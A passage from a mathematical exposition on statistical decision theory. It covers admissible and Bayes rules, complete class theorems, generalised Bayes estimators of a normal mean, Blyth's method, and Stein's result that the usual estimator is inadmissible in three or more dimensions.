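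The continuity condition often holds. An earlier version of Duanmu and Roy's paper quotes a sufficient condition from Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook. It is enough for the loss to be bounded and continuous in θ, uniformly over actions, and for the expectation of every bounded function of the data to be continuous in θ. For n tosses of a coin and squared error, the risk of every nonrandomised rule is a polynomial in θ and therefore continuous.

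### An admissible rule with no prior

Compactness and continuity also make every extended Bayes rule a Bayes rule. Write R(π, δ) for the average risk of δ under π, and suppose that for each n there is a prior πₙ under which δ comes within 1/n of the minimum average risk. If Θ is a compact metric space, some subsequence of these priors converges to a prior π, meaning that the averages of continuous functions converge. For any rule δ′, we have R(πₙ, δ) ≤ R(πₙ, δ′) + 1/n. If the risk functions are continuous, taking the limit along the subsequence gives R(π, δ) ≤ R(π, δ′), so δ is a Bayes rule for π.

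On the whole real line, the priors' mass can drift off to infinity and leave no limiting prior. This is why the sample mean is an admissible estimate of a normal mean but not a Bayes rule. Duanmu and Roy use that problem to show that their theorem needs compactness. They show that it also needs continuity by constructing a problem in which the priors converge but the risks do not.

Let Θ be the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ when θ > 0 and with probability 1 when θ = 0. The statistician sees one toss and estimates the probability of heads under squared error loss. The rule that always estimates 0 has risk θ² when θ > 0, which approaches 0 as θ does, but its risk at θ = 0 is 1.

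This rule is admissible. Suppose a rival estimates a after tails and b after heads, and its risk is never higher. Then for every θ > 0

(1 − θ)(θ − a)² + θ(θ − b)² ≤ θ².

As θ goes to 0, the left side tends to a² and the right side to 0, so a = 0. Substituting a = 0, subtracting (1 − θ)θ² from both sides and dividing by θ gives (θ − b)² ≤ θ². Letting θ go to 0 again gives b = 0, so the rival is the same rule. Randomised rivals do no better under squared error.

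But the rule is not Bayes for any prior. The probability of heads is positive in every state, so its prior mean m is positive. Always estimating t instead of 0 changes the average risk by t² − 2tm, which is negative whenever t is between 0 and 2m.

However, the rule is extended Bayes. If the prior puts all its mass on θ = 1/n, the rule's average risk is 1/n², and the minimum is 0. These priors converge to certainty that θ = 0, which is also a valid prior. But in that state the coin always lands heads, and estimating 0 is the worst possible choice.

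We can also label each state by its probability of heads. The risk functions are then continuous, but the set of states is the interval from 0 to 1 excluding 0, which is not compact. If we add a coin that never lands heads, both conditions hold, and always estimating 0 is a Bayes rule for the prior that puts all its probability on that coin. Duanmu and Roy instead keep the original states and allow a prior concentrated on an infinitesimal probability of heads.

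### When the Bayes rules form a complete class

None of this guarantees that a Bayes rule exists. In a problem with one state, let the action be any number greater than 0 and at most 1, and let the loss equal the action. A rule with expected loss c is worse by c/2 than the action c/2, so no rule is even extended admissible. Wald's 1950 book has a similar example, in which the choices are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and choice i has loss 1/i.

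With a single state, Θ is compact and every function on it is continuous, so the equivalence theorem applies to this problem. It holds vacuously, since there are no extended admissible rules and no Bayes rules. "Every admissible rule is Bayes" is also vacuously true because no rule is admissible, but the Bayes rules do not form a complete class. In general, if the Bayes rules form a complete class, then every admissible rule is Bayes, because a complete class contains every admissible rule. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi state their theorem as a result about an essentially complete class, but their proof shows only that every admissible rule is Bayes.

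The example has no best action because the action 0 is missing. If we add 0 with a loss of 0, it is the best action. If we add it with a loss of 1 instead, the set of actions is compact, but there is still no best action because the loss jumps up at 0. So we need the set of rules to be compact and risk to be lower semicontinuous in the rule. Lower semicontinuity means that when rules converge, the limiting rule's risk at each θ is no higher than the limit of their risks.

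Polson and Zantedeschi show that under these conditions a Bayes rule exists for every prior with a finite minimum average risk, because a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set. For finitely many states and finite risks, they also show that S₊, the set of vectors that some rule matches or beats, is closed. The risk set S may not be closed, because the limiting rule may have lower risk than the limit of the risks. They warn that a compact set of actions does not guarantee a compact set of rules, because a rule assigns an action to each of possibly infinitely many outcomes.

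Wald's proof that the Bayes rules form a complete class is short once one has a minimax theorem for infinite games. Let δ₀ be a rule with bounded risk that is not Bayes. Consider a game in which Nature picks θ to maximize R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ₀) and the statistician picks δ to minimize it. If Θ and the set of rules are compact in suitable senses, the statistician has a minimax rule δ₁ and Nature has an optimal prior, under which δ₁ is Bayes. Picking δ₀ would make the difference zero at every θ, so the minimax rule δ₁ must have risk no higher than that of δ₀ at any θ. The two risk functions cannot be identical, because δ₀ would then be Bayes too, so δ₁ dominates δ₀.

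If Θ is only separable (a countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every state), Nature may have no optimal prior, only a sequence of priors that approach optimality. Then δ₁ is extended Bayes, and the argument proves that the extended Bayes rules form a complete class.

Separability is also enough for the admissible rules to form a complete class. Wald proved this by contradiction, using an uncountable chain of ever better rules, but the sum-of-risks argument from the finite case also works. Let θ₁, θ₂, … be states that come arbitrarily close to every state. Given a rule δ, let δ* minimise Σ wᵢR(θᵢ, ·) among the rules at least as good as δ everywhere, with positive weights wᵢ small enough to keep the sum finite. A rule that dominated δ* would have the same sum, hence the same risk at every θᵢ and, by continuity, at every state, which contradicts dominance.

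Duanmu and Roy collect the classical theorems with their hypotheses. In the table, "compact in loss" means compact when the distance between two actions, or two states, is the most that replacing one with the other can change the loss. "Compact in risk" is defined the same way for states or rules, with risk in place of loss.

| Theorem | States | Actions, rules and loss | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
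| Wald's 1947 paper on sequential decisions | Compact in risk and in loss | Rules compact in risk, actions compact in loss | Densities, positive almost everywhere | Every extended admissible rule is Bayes. If each prior has a unique Bayes rule, the nonrandomised Bayes rules form a complete class |
| Wald's 1947 paper on essentially complete classes | Compact subset of Euclidean space | Actions compact in loss, loss continuous in θ, a unique Bayes rule for each prior | Densities jointly continuous in x and θ | Every Bayes rule is admissible, and the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class |
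| Wald's 1949 theorem, in a later form | No condition | Rules compact, risk lower semicontinuous in the rule | No condition | The extended Bayes rules form an essentially complete class |
| James Berger's 1985 textbook | Compact subset of Euclidean space | Actions a compact subset of Euclidean space, loss continuous in the action, all risks continuous in θ | Densities or discrete probabilities, jointly continuous in x and θ | The Bayes rules form a complete class |

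In his 1950 book, Wald derived the compactness of the set of decision rules from the assumptions that the loss is bounded, the set of final actions is compact in loss, and the data are either discrete or have densities. He also assumed conditions on the cost of sampling and on which rules are available. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), Lucien Le Cam later replaced the bounded loss with a lower semicontinuous one, which may be infinite, and removed the need for densities and for a compact set of actions.

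The uniqueness condition in Wald's second 1947 paper excludes problems like the one with the two-tailed coin, where someone certain of coin A can say anything after heads. The word "essentially" in the paper's conclusion matters less, because the class of all Bayes rules is complete whenever it is essentially complete. Whether a rule is Bayes depends only on its risk function, so if a Bayes rule does at least as well in every state as a rule that is not Bayes, their risk functions differ somewhere and the Bayes rule dominates. The distinction between complete and essentially complete matters for smaller classes, such as one that contains a single Bayes rule for each prior.

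### Full-support priors

With finitely many states, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state positive mass. A prior on an interval cannot do that, since only countably many points can have positive mass. Full support on an infinite Θ instead means positive mass on every nonempty open set, and the proof of admissibility then needs continuity.

A Bayes rule δ for a full-support prior π is admissible if its average risk is finite and all risk functions are continuous. Suppose δ′ dominates δ, with strictly lower risk at θ₀. By continuity, R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ′) exceeds some fixed positive number on a neighbourhood of θ₀. This neighbourhood has positive mass under π, and the difference is nonnegative elsewhere, so δ′ has a lower average risk than δ. This contradicts the assumption that δ is Bayes.

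The proof does not use compactness of Θ. For example, a coin's probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1. After S heads in n tosses, the Bayes estimate of that probability under a uniform prior and squared error is (S + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is admissible because the uniform prior has full support.

If risk functions are not continuous, a Bayes rule can be inadmissible even when the prior has full support. Suppose there are no data and the prior on the state θ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. One action has zero loss in every state, and the other has a loss of 1 if θ is exactly 1/2 and zero otherwise. Both have an average risk of zero, so both are Bayes, but the first dominates the second.

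### When randomised rules can be ignored

The hyperplane argument uses mixtures to make the set of risk functions convex. Without mixtures, an admissible rule may not be Bayes, even in a finite problem. For example, suppose the only rules available are the two constant guesses and contradicting the toss. Contradicting the toss is admissible, but it is not Bayes, because its average risk is 0.7 under any prior, and at least one of the constant guesses has an average risk of 0.5 or less.

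If the loss is convex in the action, the statistician can do without randomised rules. Suppose that after seeing x a rule draws one of the actions a₁, …, aₘ with probabilities q₁, …, qₘ, and let ā = Σ qᵢaᵢ be their mean. The set of actions must be convex, so that ā is itself an action. Jensen's inequality for convex functions gives

L(θ, ā) ≤ Σ qᵢL(θ, aᵢ) for every θ.

Averaging over x shows that the rule that always takes the mean action has no higher risk than the randomised rule at any θ. If the loss is strictly convex, the inequality is strict whenever the draw can produce different actions, so a finite-risk rule that randomises with positive probability in some state is inadmissible.

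Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, is also convex. A forecaster who announces 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability has an expected loss of 0.916 whichever way the coin lands, while one who announces 0.5 has a loss of 0.693.

With convex loss, the equivalence theorem for compact problems also holds among nonrandomised rules. If a mixture improved on a nonrandomised rule by at least ε at every θ, the rule that takes the mixture's mean action would too. So a rule that is extended admissible among nonrandomised rules is also extended admissible among their mixtures, and by the theorem it is Bayes for some prior.

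Duanmu and Roy limit their result on convex loss to finite mixtures because two problems can arise with more general randomised rules. Jensen's inequality can fail if the actions belong to an infinite-dimensional space, and the mean action may not be a measurable function of the data, which would leave its risk undefined.

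## Unbounded parameters: limits of Bayes rules and improper priors

The mean of a normal distribution can be any real number, so the set of states is not compact and the theorems for compact problems do not apply. In the standard estimation problem, the statistician sees one observation x from a d-dimensional normal distribution with unknown mean θ and identity covariance, so its coordinates are independent with variance 1. The loss from an estimate a is ‖a − θ‖², the sum of the squared coordinate errors. A sample of n observations reduces to the same problem, because the sample mean contains all the sample's information about θ and multiplying it by √n restores the variance to 1.

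The simplest estimate of θ is x. Its risk is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which is d at every θ. In one and two dimensions x is admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule for any proper prior.

### Why x is not a Bayes rule

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value is θ for every θ, and x is unbiased. Under squared error, an unbiased estimator can be a Bayes rule only if its Bayes risk is zero. The Bayes risk of x is d under every prior, so x is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

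To prove the theorem for a single coordinate, draw θ from the prior and then x from its distribution given θ, and let E be the average over both draws. Suppose δ is unbiased and Bayes, and E[θ²] and E[δ²] are finite. We can compute E[δθ] in two ways.

1. Average over θ first, with x fixed. The average of θ given x is the posterior mean, which is the Bayes estimate δ(x). So E[δθ] = E[δ²].

2. Average over x first, with θ fixed. The average of δ given θ is θ, because δ is unbiased. So E[δθ] = E[θ²].

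The Bayes risk is therefore E[δ²] − 2E[δθ] + E[θ²] = 0.

Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, describe the two averages as linear operators. One turns a function of θ into its posterior mean, and the other turns an estimator into its expected value. Bickel and Blackwell (1967), in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, credit the theorem to an earlier book and extend it to other losses, with a broader definition of unbiasedness to match.

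The theorem also holds when E[θ²] is infinite. *Bayes estimation* (2003), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a Cauchy prior, under which θ has no mean. A Bayes estimator still exists because the estimator x has finite Bayes risk. The notes' proof for such priors integrates θ² − δ² in two orders, which is safe only if that difference is integrable, and it is not integrable for δ = x and the Cauchy prior.

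A bounded function repairs the proof. If the Bayes risk is finite, δ − θ has mean zero given x and mean zero given θ. So E[(δ − θ) arctan δ] and E[(δ − θ) arctan θ] are both zero, and subtracting them gives

E[(δ − θ)(arctan δ − arctan θ)] = 0.

The arctangent is increasing, so the product inside is positive whenever δ and θ differ. They must then be equal with probability one.

In other words, the data must reveal θ exactly. After S heads in n tosses of a coin, S/n is an unbiased estimate of the probability of heads. As the notes point out, the theorem implies that S/n is not Bayes for any prior that gives positive probability to the values strictly between 0 and 1. It is Bayes for priors that allow only coins that always or never land heads, since a single toss identifies such a coin. In the normal problem, the data cannot distinguish any two values of θ with certainty, so only a prior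 concentrated on one point could give a Bayes risk of zero. Even under that prior, the Bayes risk of x is d.

### Three ways in which x is nearly Bayes

Under the prior N(0, k²I), the coordinates of θ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance k². The Bayes rule is the posterior mean, k²x/(k² + 1). With k = 10, it multiplies x by 100/101. As k grows, the estimate converges to x for every x, so the estimator x is a limit of Bayes rules.

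The Bayes risks also converge. Write c for k²/(k² + 1). The estimate cx has variance c² in each coordinate and a bias of −(1 − c)θ, so its risk is

c²d + (1 − c)²‖θ‖².

The prior average of ‖θ‖² is k²d, which makes the Bayes risk dk²/(k² + 1). The risk of x is d, so its excess over the minimum is

d − dk²/(k² + 1) = d/(k² + 1).

This excess tends to zero as k grows, so x is extended Bayes. In one dimension with k = 10, the excess is about 0.0099. The Bayes rule does not dominate x, because it has lower risk only where ‖θ‖² is below d(2k² + 1), or where θ is within about 14.2 of zero in this example.

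The estimator x is generalised Bayes with respect to the flat prior, which has density 1 at every θ. The prior's total mass is infinite, but the product of prior and likelihood has a finite integral over θ for each x. Dividing the product by that integral gives the posterior N(x, I), whose mean is x.

A generalised Bayes rule minimises the posterior expected loss for each x, but it may not minimise the risk integrated over the prior. Under the flat prior this integral is infinite for every estimator, so it cannot be used to rank them. Duanmu and Roy therefore distinguish a normal form, in which a rule minimises the integrated risk and that risk must be finite, from an extensive form, in which a rule minimises the posterior expected loss. They credit Stone with proving that the normal form implies the extensive form when the data have densities. The converse fails for the estimator x under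 the flat prior.

### Admissible rules as limits of Bayes rules

For each of these three properties there is a theorem that every admissible rule has it, under suitable conditions. The theorem about limits has a convenient version by Lawrence Brown, whose early work, according to Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, dealt largely with the admissibility of estimators of a vector. Duanmu and Roy give its conditions as follows:

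- the set of actions is a closed convex subset of a Euclidean space;
- the data have strictly positive densities with respect to a common measure;
- for every θ, the loss is lower semicontinuous and strictly convex in the action, and tends to infinity as the action does.

Under these conditions, for every admissible rule δ* there are priors π₁, π₂, …, each supported on finitely many states, whose Bayes estimates at x converge to δ*(x) for almost every x.

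The proof is short if the risk functions are continuous and some sequence of states θ₁, θ₂, … comes arbitrarily close to every state.

1. Take the game from Wald's proof that the Bayes rules form a complete class, with δ* as the rule to compare against and Nature limited to priors on the first n states. The statistician's minimax rule δₙ is Bayes for one of these priors, and its risk is no higher than that of δ* at any of the n states.

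2. The loss tends to infinity with the action, so rules with bounded risk cannot send their estimates off to infinity. Some subsequence of the δₙ then converges weakly to a rule δ, which may be randomised. (Weak convergence means, roughly, that the distribution of the action converges when one averages it over any set of data.) The risk of δ is no higher than that of δ* at any θᵢ, and by continuity at any state.

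3. Since δ* is admissible, δ has the same risk function. If δ differed from δ*, taking the mean of their actions would lower the risk, because the loss is strictly convex, and the resulting rule would dominate δ*. So δ is δ*, and it is not randomised.

4. When nonrandomised rules converge weakly to a nonrandomised rule, they converge in probability, and a further subsequence converges at almost every x.

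The first two steps also work for an inadmissible rule δ*. They show that some weak limit of Bayes rules has risk no higher than that of δ* at every parameter value, so the weak limits form an essentially complete class. Wald and Le Cam proved closure theorems of this kind, which require only that the set of rules be compact and the risks be lower semicontinuous in the rule. Strict convexity turns weak limits into limits at almost every x.

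How much the closure theorem excludes depends on the problem. Kudo notes in *Bayes Class and Wald Class* that under Wald's compactness and continuity assumptions, the closure contains only the Bayes rules. He also cites an example by T. Kusama in which the closure contains every rule, so the theorem excludes nothing.

Polson and Zantedeschi treat two statements as equivalent: that every admissible rule is Bayes or a pointwise limit of Bayes rules, and that the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. They assume compactness, which the normal problem lacks, and the equivalence fails there. In one dimension, x is admissible and a limit of Bayes rules, but no Bayes rule has risk as low as that of x at every θ. Because x is admissible, such a rule would have the same risk function as x, and averaging the two estimates would then give a rule that dominates x.

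### Admissible rules as extended Bayes rules

Wald called extended Bayes rules "Bayes solutions in the wide sense". The later form of his 1949 theorem shows that they form an essentially complete class under the same two conditions as the closure theorem. Hashimoto and Kudo (1968), in *A unified concept of admissibility of statistical decision functions*, prove that the class is complete if the risks are bounded below and two further conditions hold.

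The first condition is that for every mixture of two available rules, some available rule has risk at least as low as the mixture at every θ. For the second, suppose f is a function such that, for every finite set of states and every margin of error, some available rule has risks within that margin of f on the set. Then some available rule must have risk no higher than f at every θ.

The normal problem satisfies both conditions. Rules can be mixed, and if a sequence of rules has bounded risk at a single θ, their estimates cannot diverge to infinity. The rules therefore have a weak limit, whose risk is no higher than the limit of their risks.

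For the proof, suppose δ is not extended Bayes. Then there is an ε > 0 such that the Bayes risk of δ exceeds the minimum by at least ε under every prior supported on finitely many states. Let ε be the largest such number.

1. For any finite set of states, the hyperplane argument gives a rule that improves on δ by at least ε at each of them. If there were no such rule, a hyperplane would supply a prior on those states under which the excess was below ε.

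2. As the finite set grows to include more and more states, the risk functions of these rules approximate some function that is at least ε below the risk of δ everywhere. By the second condition, a single rule δ′ does at least as well as that function, so it improves on δ by ε at every θ.

3. The excess Bayes risk of δ′ is lower than that of δ by at least ε under every prior. Since ε was as large as possible, the excess of δ′ comes arbitrarily close to zero, and δ′ is extended Bayes.

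So for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it dominates by a fixed margin. Every extended admissible rule, and in particular every admissible one, is therefore extended Bayes.

This theorem uses a different limit from Brown's. The rule stays fixed while the priors change, and its excess Bayes risk tends to zero. The Bayes rules for those priors need not converge to the fixed rule.

### From a sequence of priors to one improper prior

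For the estimator x, the normal priors with growing variance lead to the flat prior. According to Duanmu and Roy, Jerome Sacks asked whether every limit of Bayes estimators is itself Bayes for some measure on the states. In *Generalized Bayes Solutions in Estimation Problems* (1963), Sacks proved that this is true when the data have exponential densities, which include the normal.

For the normal mean, a formula for the posterior mean makes the argument easy to follow. Let φ be the density of N(0, I), and let π be a prior, proper or improper, for which

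m(x) = ∫ φ(x − θ) π(dθ)

is finite at every x. If π is proper, m is the probability density of x before θ is known. The gradient of φ(x − θ) with respect to x is (θ − x)φ(x − θ), so dividing the gradient of m by m gives the posterior mean of θ − x. The Bayes estimate is therefore

x + ∇ log m(x),

the form in which Roshka (2026), in *Beyond Brown's radial tests*, states Brown's results. This gives a second proof that x is not Bayes for a proper prior. The estimate equals x only if m is constant, but under a proper prior m must integrate to 1 over the whole space, which no constant does.

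Suppose Bayes estimates δ₁, δ₂, … for proper priors π₁, π₂, … converge to an estimate δ at almost every x. In one dimension, we can construct a prior for δ as follows.

1. Multiply each prior by a constant so that the integral of e^(−θ²/2) under it is 1. The Bayes estimates do not change, because a constant factor cancels in Bayes' formula.

2. Let Mₙ(x) = ∫ e^(xθ) e^(−θ²/2) πₙ(dθ). By the formula for the posterior mean, the derivative of log Mₙ is δₙ. Since Mₙ(0) = 1, it follows that log Mₙ(x) is the integral of δₙ from 0 to x.

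3. A posterior mean increases with x, so convergence at almost every x keeps the δₙ bounded on every bounded interval. Their integrals then converge, and Mₙ(x) tends to a finite limit M(x) for every x.

4. Mₙ is the Laplace transform of the measure e^(−θ²/2) πₙ(dθ). When such transforms converge everywhere to a finite function, the measures converge to one whose transform is that function. Multiplying the limiting measure by e^(θ²/2) gives a prior π, and the estimate for π is the derivative of log M, which is δ.

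Each πₙ has finite mass, but the constants in the first step can grow without limit, so π can have infinite mass. For the priors N(0, k²), rescaling keeps the density near the origin from vanishing as k grows, and the limit is the flat prior.

The converse, that every generalised Bayes rule is a limit of Bayes rules, is simpler. Restricting an improper prior with finite m to θ within distance n of zero, and dividing by its mass there, gives a proper prior. The estimates for these proper priors converge to the generalised Bayes estimate as n grows. So for a normal mean under squared error, the limits of Bayes rules are the same estimators as the generalised Bayes rules, if proper priors count as a special case of generalised ones.

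Together with Brown's theorem on limits, this shows that every admissible estimator of a normal mean is generalised Bayes. The result generalises to exponential families, in which the density of x is proportional to e^(θ·x) with respect to a fixed measure. Duanmu and Roy state that, for such families with finitely many parameters, every admissible estimator is generalised Bayes in the extensive form if the loss is jointly continuous in θ and the action, is strictly convex in the action, and tends to infinity as the action does. Stone extended Sacks's result to estimating the mean of a one-dimensional exponential family, and Brown extended it to several dimensions. The general statement comes from Berger and Srinivasan's *Generalized Bayes Estimators in Multivariate Problems* (1978).

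### Inadmissible rules that are nearly Bayes

These theorems all give necessary conditions for admissibility, but none gives a sufficient condition. Four estimates of a one-dimensional normal mean show how the conditions differ.

| Estimate | Generalised Bayes, and so a limit of Bayes rules | Extended Bayes | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x + 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 if x is between −1.96 and 1.96, otherwise x | No | Yes | No |
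| x + 2x/(x² + 1) | Yes | Yes | No |

The estimate x + 1 has bias 1 and risk 2 at every θ, so it is dominated by x, which has risk 1. But under the prior N(k², k²) the Bayes estimate is k²(x + 1)/(k² + 1), which converges to x + 1 as k grows. The prior mean grows as fast as the prior variance, so its contribution to the estimate tends to 1. After rescaling, these priors converge to the improper prior with density e^θ, for which x + 1 is generalised Bayes. It is not extended Bayes, because the Bayes risk of x is lower by 1 under every prior.

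The estimate in the third row is x if a test at the 5% level rejects θ = 0, and 0 otherwise. Under the prior N(0, k²), its Bayes risk exceeds that of x by at most 1.96² times the probability that x lands between −1.96 and 1.96. That probability tends to zero as k grows, so the estimate is extended Bayes. But it jumps from 0 to 1.96 as x passes 1.96, while generalised Bayes estimates have the form x + m′(x)/m(x), which is smooth in x. The estimate is therefore not generalised Bayes, so by the theorem for exponential families some other estimate dominates it, though the theorem does not identify which one.

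A lack of smoothness is enough to rule out an estimator, so Berger and Srinivasan also ask which estimators would be generalised Bayes if properly smoothed. They derive necessary conditions for a class that includes many of the ridge regression and empirical Bayes estimators in use.

The last estimate in the table meets both conditions and is still inadmissible. It is generalised Bayes for the prior with density θ², which gives m(x) = x² + 1. Write g(x) for the correction 2x/(x² + 1). Integration by parts gives E[(x − θ)g(x)] = E[g′(x)], where the expectations are for fixed θ, so the risk is

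1 + E[2g′(x) + g(x)²] = 1 + 4E[1/(x² + 1)²].

This is above 1 at every θ and equals 3 at θ = 0, so x dominates the estimate. But the difference in risk shrinks rapidly as θ moves away from zero, and a prior N(0, k²) with large k puts little probability near zero. The average difference therefore tends to zero as k grows. The excess Bayes risk of x also tends to zero, so the estimate is extended Bayes.

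Kudo notes that, under the conditions of the Wald–Le Cam theorem, the rules that are both extended Bayes and in the closure of the Bayes rules form a complete class. A statistician can safely discard any rule outside this smaller class, but the class can still contain inadmissible rules. In the last example, the estimate x is in the class in every dimension, although other estimates dominate it in three or more dimensions.

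## How a rule is proved admissible or shown to be dominated

A proof of admissibility needs more than the necessary conditions in the theorems above.

### When the Bayes rule is unique

If all the Bayes rules for some prior have the same risk function, they are admissible. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, applies this to trials that compare several treatments, or arms. The researcher sees an estimated mean outcome for each of J arms and picks one arm. The estimates are jointly normal with a known covariance matrix, and the true means lie in a bounded range. The loss is regret, the true mean of the best arm minus that of the chosen arm.

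Joo looks for the rule with the lowest maximum risk and finds it through Wald's game against Nature. With J arms, Nature has an optimal prior that puts mass on exactly J vectors of means, one for each arm, in which that arm is best. A Bayes rule for this prior picks the arm with the highest posterior mean. With normal data, ties have probability zero, so all Bayes rules for this prior agree on almost all data and have the same risk function. The rule is therefore admissible, even though its prior puts mass on only J vectors.

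With two arms, the rule picks the arm with the higher estimate. With three or more arms and unequal variances, it requires stronger evidence to pick a high-variance arm. In that case, picking the arm with the highest estimate does not minimise the maximum risk, although that alone does not make it inadmissible.

The estimate x of a normal mean needs a different argument, because it is not a Bayes rule for any proper prior.

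### Blyth's method

The standard argument for such rules goes back to Blyth's *On Minimax Statistical Decision Procedures and their Admissibility* (1951). It uses a sequence of priors under which the rule is nearly Bayes, and compares the rule's excess Bayes risk with the prior mass of a fixed region. Both may go to zero along the sequence.

Let Θ be an open subset of d-dimensional space, and suppose all risk functions are continuous. Then δ is admissible if there are priors π₁, π₂, …, under which it has finite Bayes risk, such that for every nonempty open set U

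(excess Bayes risk of δ under πₙ) / πₙ(U) → 0.

For the proof, suppose δ′ dominates δ and has strictly lower risk at θ₀. By continuity of the risk functions, δ′ improves on δ by at least some ε > 0 on an open set U around θ₀, and it is no worse elsewhere. Its average risk under πₙ is therefore lower than that of δ by at least επₙ(U). The excess Bayes risk of δ is at least this much, so its ratio to πₙ(U) is at least ε for every n and cannot tend to zero.

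*Admissibility of solution estimators for stochastic optimization* (2019) applies the theorem to a problem with a quadratic objective, but its statement of the theorem requires continuity only of δ, which is not enough. Suppose there are no data, one action has a loss of 1 in every state, and another has the same loss except at θ = 1/2, where its loss is 0. Under a uniform prior, the first action has no excess Bayes risk, yet the second dominates it. Blyth claimed admissibility only among rules with continuous risk. This is no restriction for a normal mean under squared error, because every rule with finite risk has continuous risk.

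*A Review of Brown 1971 (in)admissibility results* (Maruyama and Strawderman, 2021) gives a version for this problem that doesn't use open sets. If δ′ dominates δ, the average of the two estimates has strictly lower risk than δ at every θ, because squared error is strictly convex. The proof rescales the priors into finite measures whose densities increase along the sequence. The averaged estimate then has lower Bayes risk than δ by some positive amount under the first measure, and by at least that amount under every later one. So if the excess Bayes risk of δ under these measures tends to zero, δ is admissible.

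### The normal mean in one and two dimensions

Under the prior N(0, k²I), the excess Bayes risk of x is d/(k² + 1), which falls like 1/k². The prior mass of any fixed bounded open set falls like 1/kᵈ, because the prior spreads out in d directions. The ratio of excess risk to prior mass therefore behaves like kᵈ⁻². Its values for the ball of radius 1 around the origin are as follows.

| Dimension | Ratio at k = 10 | Ratio at k = 100 |
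|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 112 | 1,128 |

In one dimension the ratio tends to zero like 1/k, so x is admissible. In two dimensions it tends to 4, so the proof fails, but other priors may work. We need a formula for the excess to find them.

For a finite measure π on the states, the Bayes estimate is again x + ∇ log m(x), where m(x) is the integral of φ(x − θ) over π. For given data, the posterior expected loss of any other estimate exceeds the minimum by its squared distance from the Bayes estimate. The excess Bayes risk of x is therefore

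∫ ‖∇ log m‖² m dx = 4 ∫ ‖∇√m‖² dx.

So the excess is small if √m changes slowly. Let π have density j(θ)², where j equals 1 within distance 1 of the origin and falls to 0 at distance n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖∇m(x)‖² is at most 4m(x) times the average of ‖∇j‖² with weights φ(x − θ). Dividing by m(x) and integrating over x bounds the excess by 4 ∫ ‖∇j‖² dθ.

If j depends only on the distance r from the origin, this integral is a constant times

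∫ j′(r)² rᵈ⁻¹ dr, taken from 1 to n.

The factor rᵈ⁻¹ appears because the area of a sphere of radius r is proportional to it. Since j must fall by 1, the smallest possible value is the reciprocal of ∫ r¹⁻ᵈ dr over the same range. This is 1/(n − 1) in one dimension and 1/log n in two. In three dimensions it is 1/(1 − 1/n), which never drops below 1, however far the prior extends.

The best choice in two dimensions is j(r) = 1 − log r/log n, which makes the excess at most 8π/log n. As n grows, j tends to 1 everywhere, so the mass of a bounded open set tends to its area. The ratio in Blyth's theorem therefore tends to zero, and x is admissible. The bound shrinks slowly and is still 1.8 when n is a million. Johnstone credits these priors to Brown and Hwang's 1982 work.

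The first proof for two dimensions used no priors. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that if any rule dominated x, a rule of the form h(‖x‖)x would do so too, because one can average a rule over all rotations. A lower bound on risk in terms of bias then gives a function ψ of t = ‖θ‖², not identically zero, with ψ′ ≥ ψ²/(4t). Integrating from t₀ to t gives

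1/ψ(t₀) − 1/ψ(t) ≥ ¼ log(t/t₀).

If ψ(t₀) is positive, the left side is at most 1/ψ(t₀), but the right side grows without limit. If ψ(t₀) is negative, the same contradiction arises as t goes to zero. Both proofs work in two dimensions only because the logarithm is unbounded.

In harder problems, most of the work in Blyth's method is showing that the excess tends to zero. *Admissible estimators of a multivariate normal mean vector* (2020) does this for a normal mean when the scale of the errors is also unknown. The integrand goes to zero at each point, and most of the proof bounds it by an integrable function so that the integral also goes to zero. The proof in *On admissible estimation of a mean vector when the scale is unknown* (2021) needs priors with two cutoffs, and one grows like the logarithm of the other to keep the bounds finite.

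### Stein's phenomenon

In three or more dimensions x is inadmissible. Stein proved this in the same paper by showing that (1 − b/(a + ‖x‖²))x dominates x if b is small and a is large. He had begun with a "conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible", and he thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to break it down. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule and its exact risk. The James–Stein rule is

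(1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖²) x.

To find its risk, write an estimate as x + g(x). Integrating by parts in each coordinate, as in the one-dimensional example of x + 2x/(x² + 1), gives

risk = d + E[‖g(x)‖² + 2 div g(x)],

where div g is the sum of the derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂xᵢ. Take g(x) = −cx/‖x‖². Then ‖g‖² = c²/‖x‖², and div g = −c(d − 2)/‖x‖². The infinite value of g at the origin does not affect the integration when d ≥ 3, and the risk is

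d − (2c(d − 2) − c²) E[1/‖x‖²].

This is below d at every θ if c is between 0 and 2(d − 2). The best choice is c = d − 2, which gives the James–Stein rule a risk of

d − (d − 2)² E[1/‖x‖²].

At θ = 0, ‖x‖² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(d − 2), so the risk is d − (d − 2) = 2 for every d ≥ 3. With ten unknown means, the risk is 2 instead of 10 if all of them are 0, and 6.2 if all of them are 1. As ‖θ‖ grows, the risk approaches d from below, and the improvement is close to (d − 2)²/‖θ‖². Stein had already shown that no rule of the form h(‖x‖)x can guarantee an improvement of c/‖θ‖² at all large θ if c > (d − 2)².

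### Why shrinking helps

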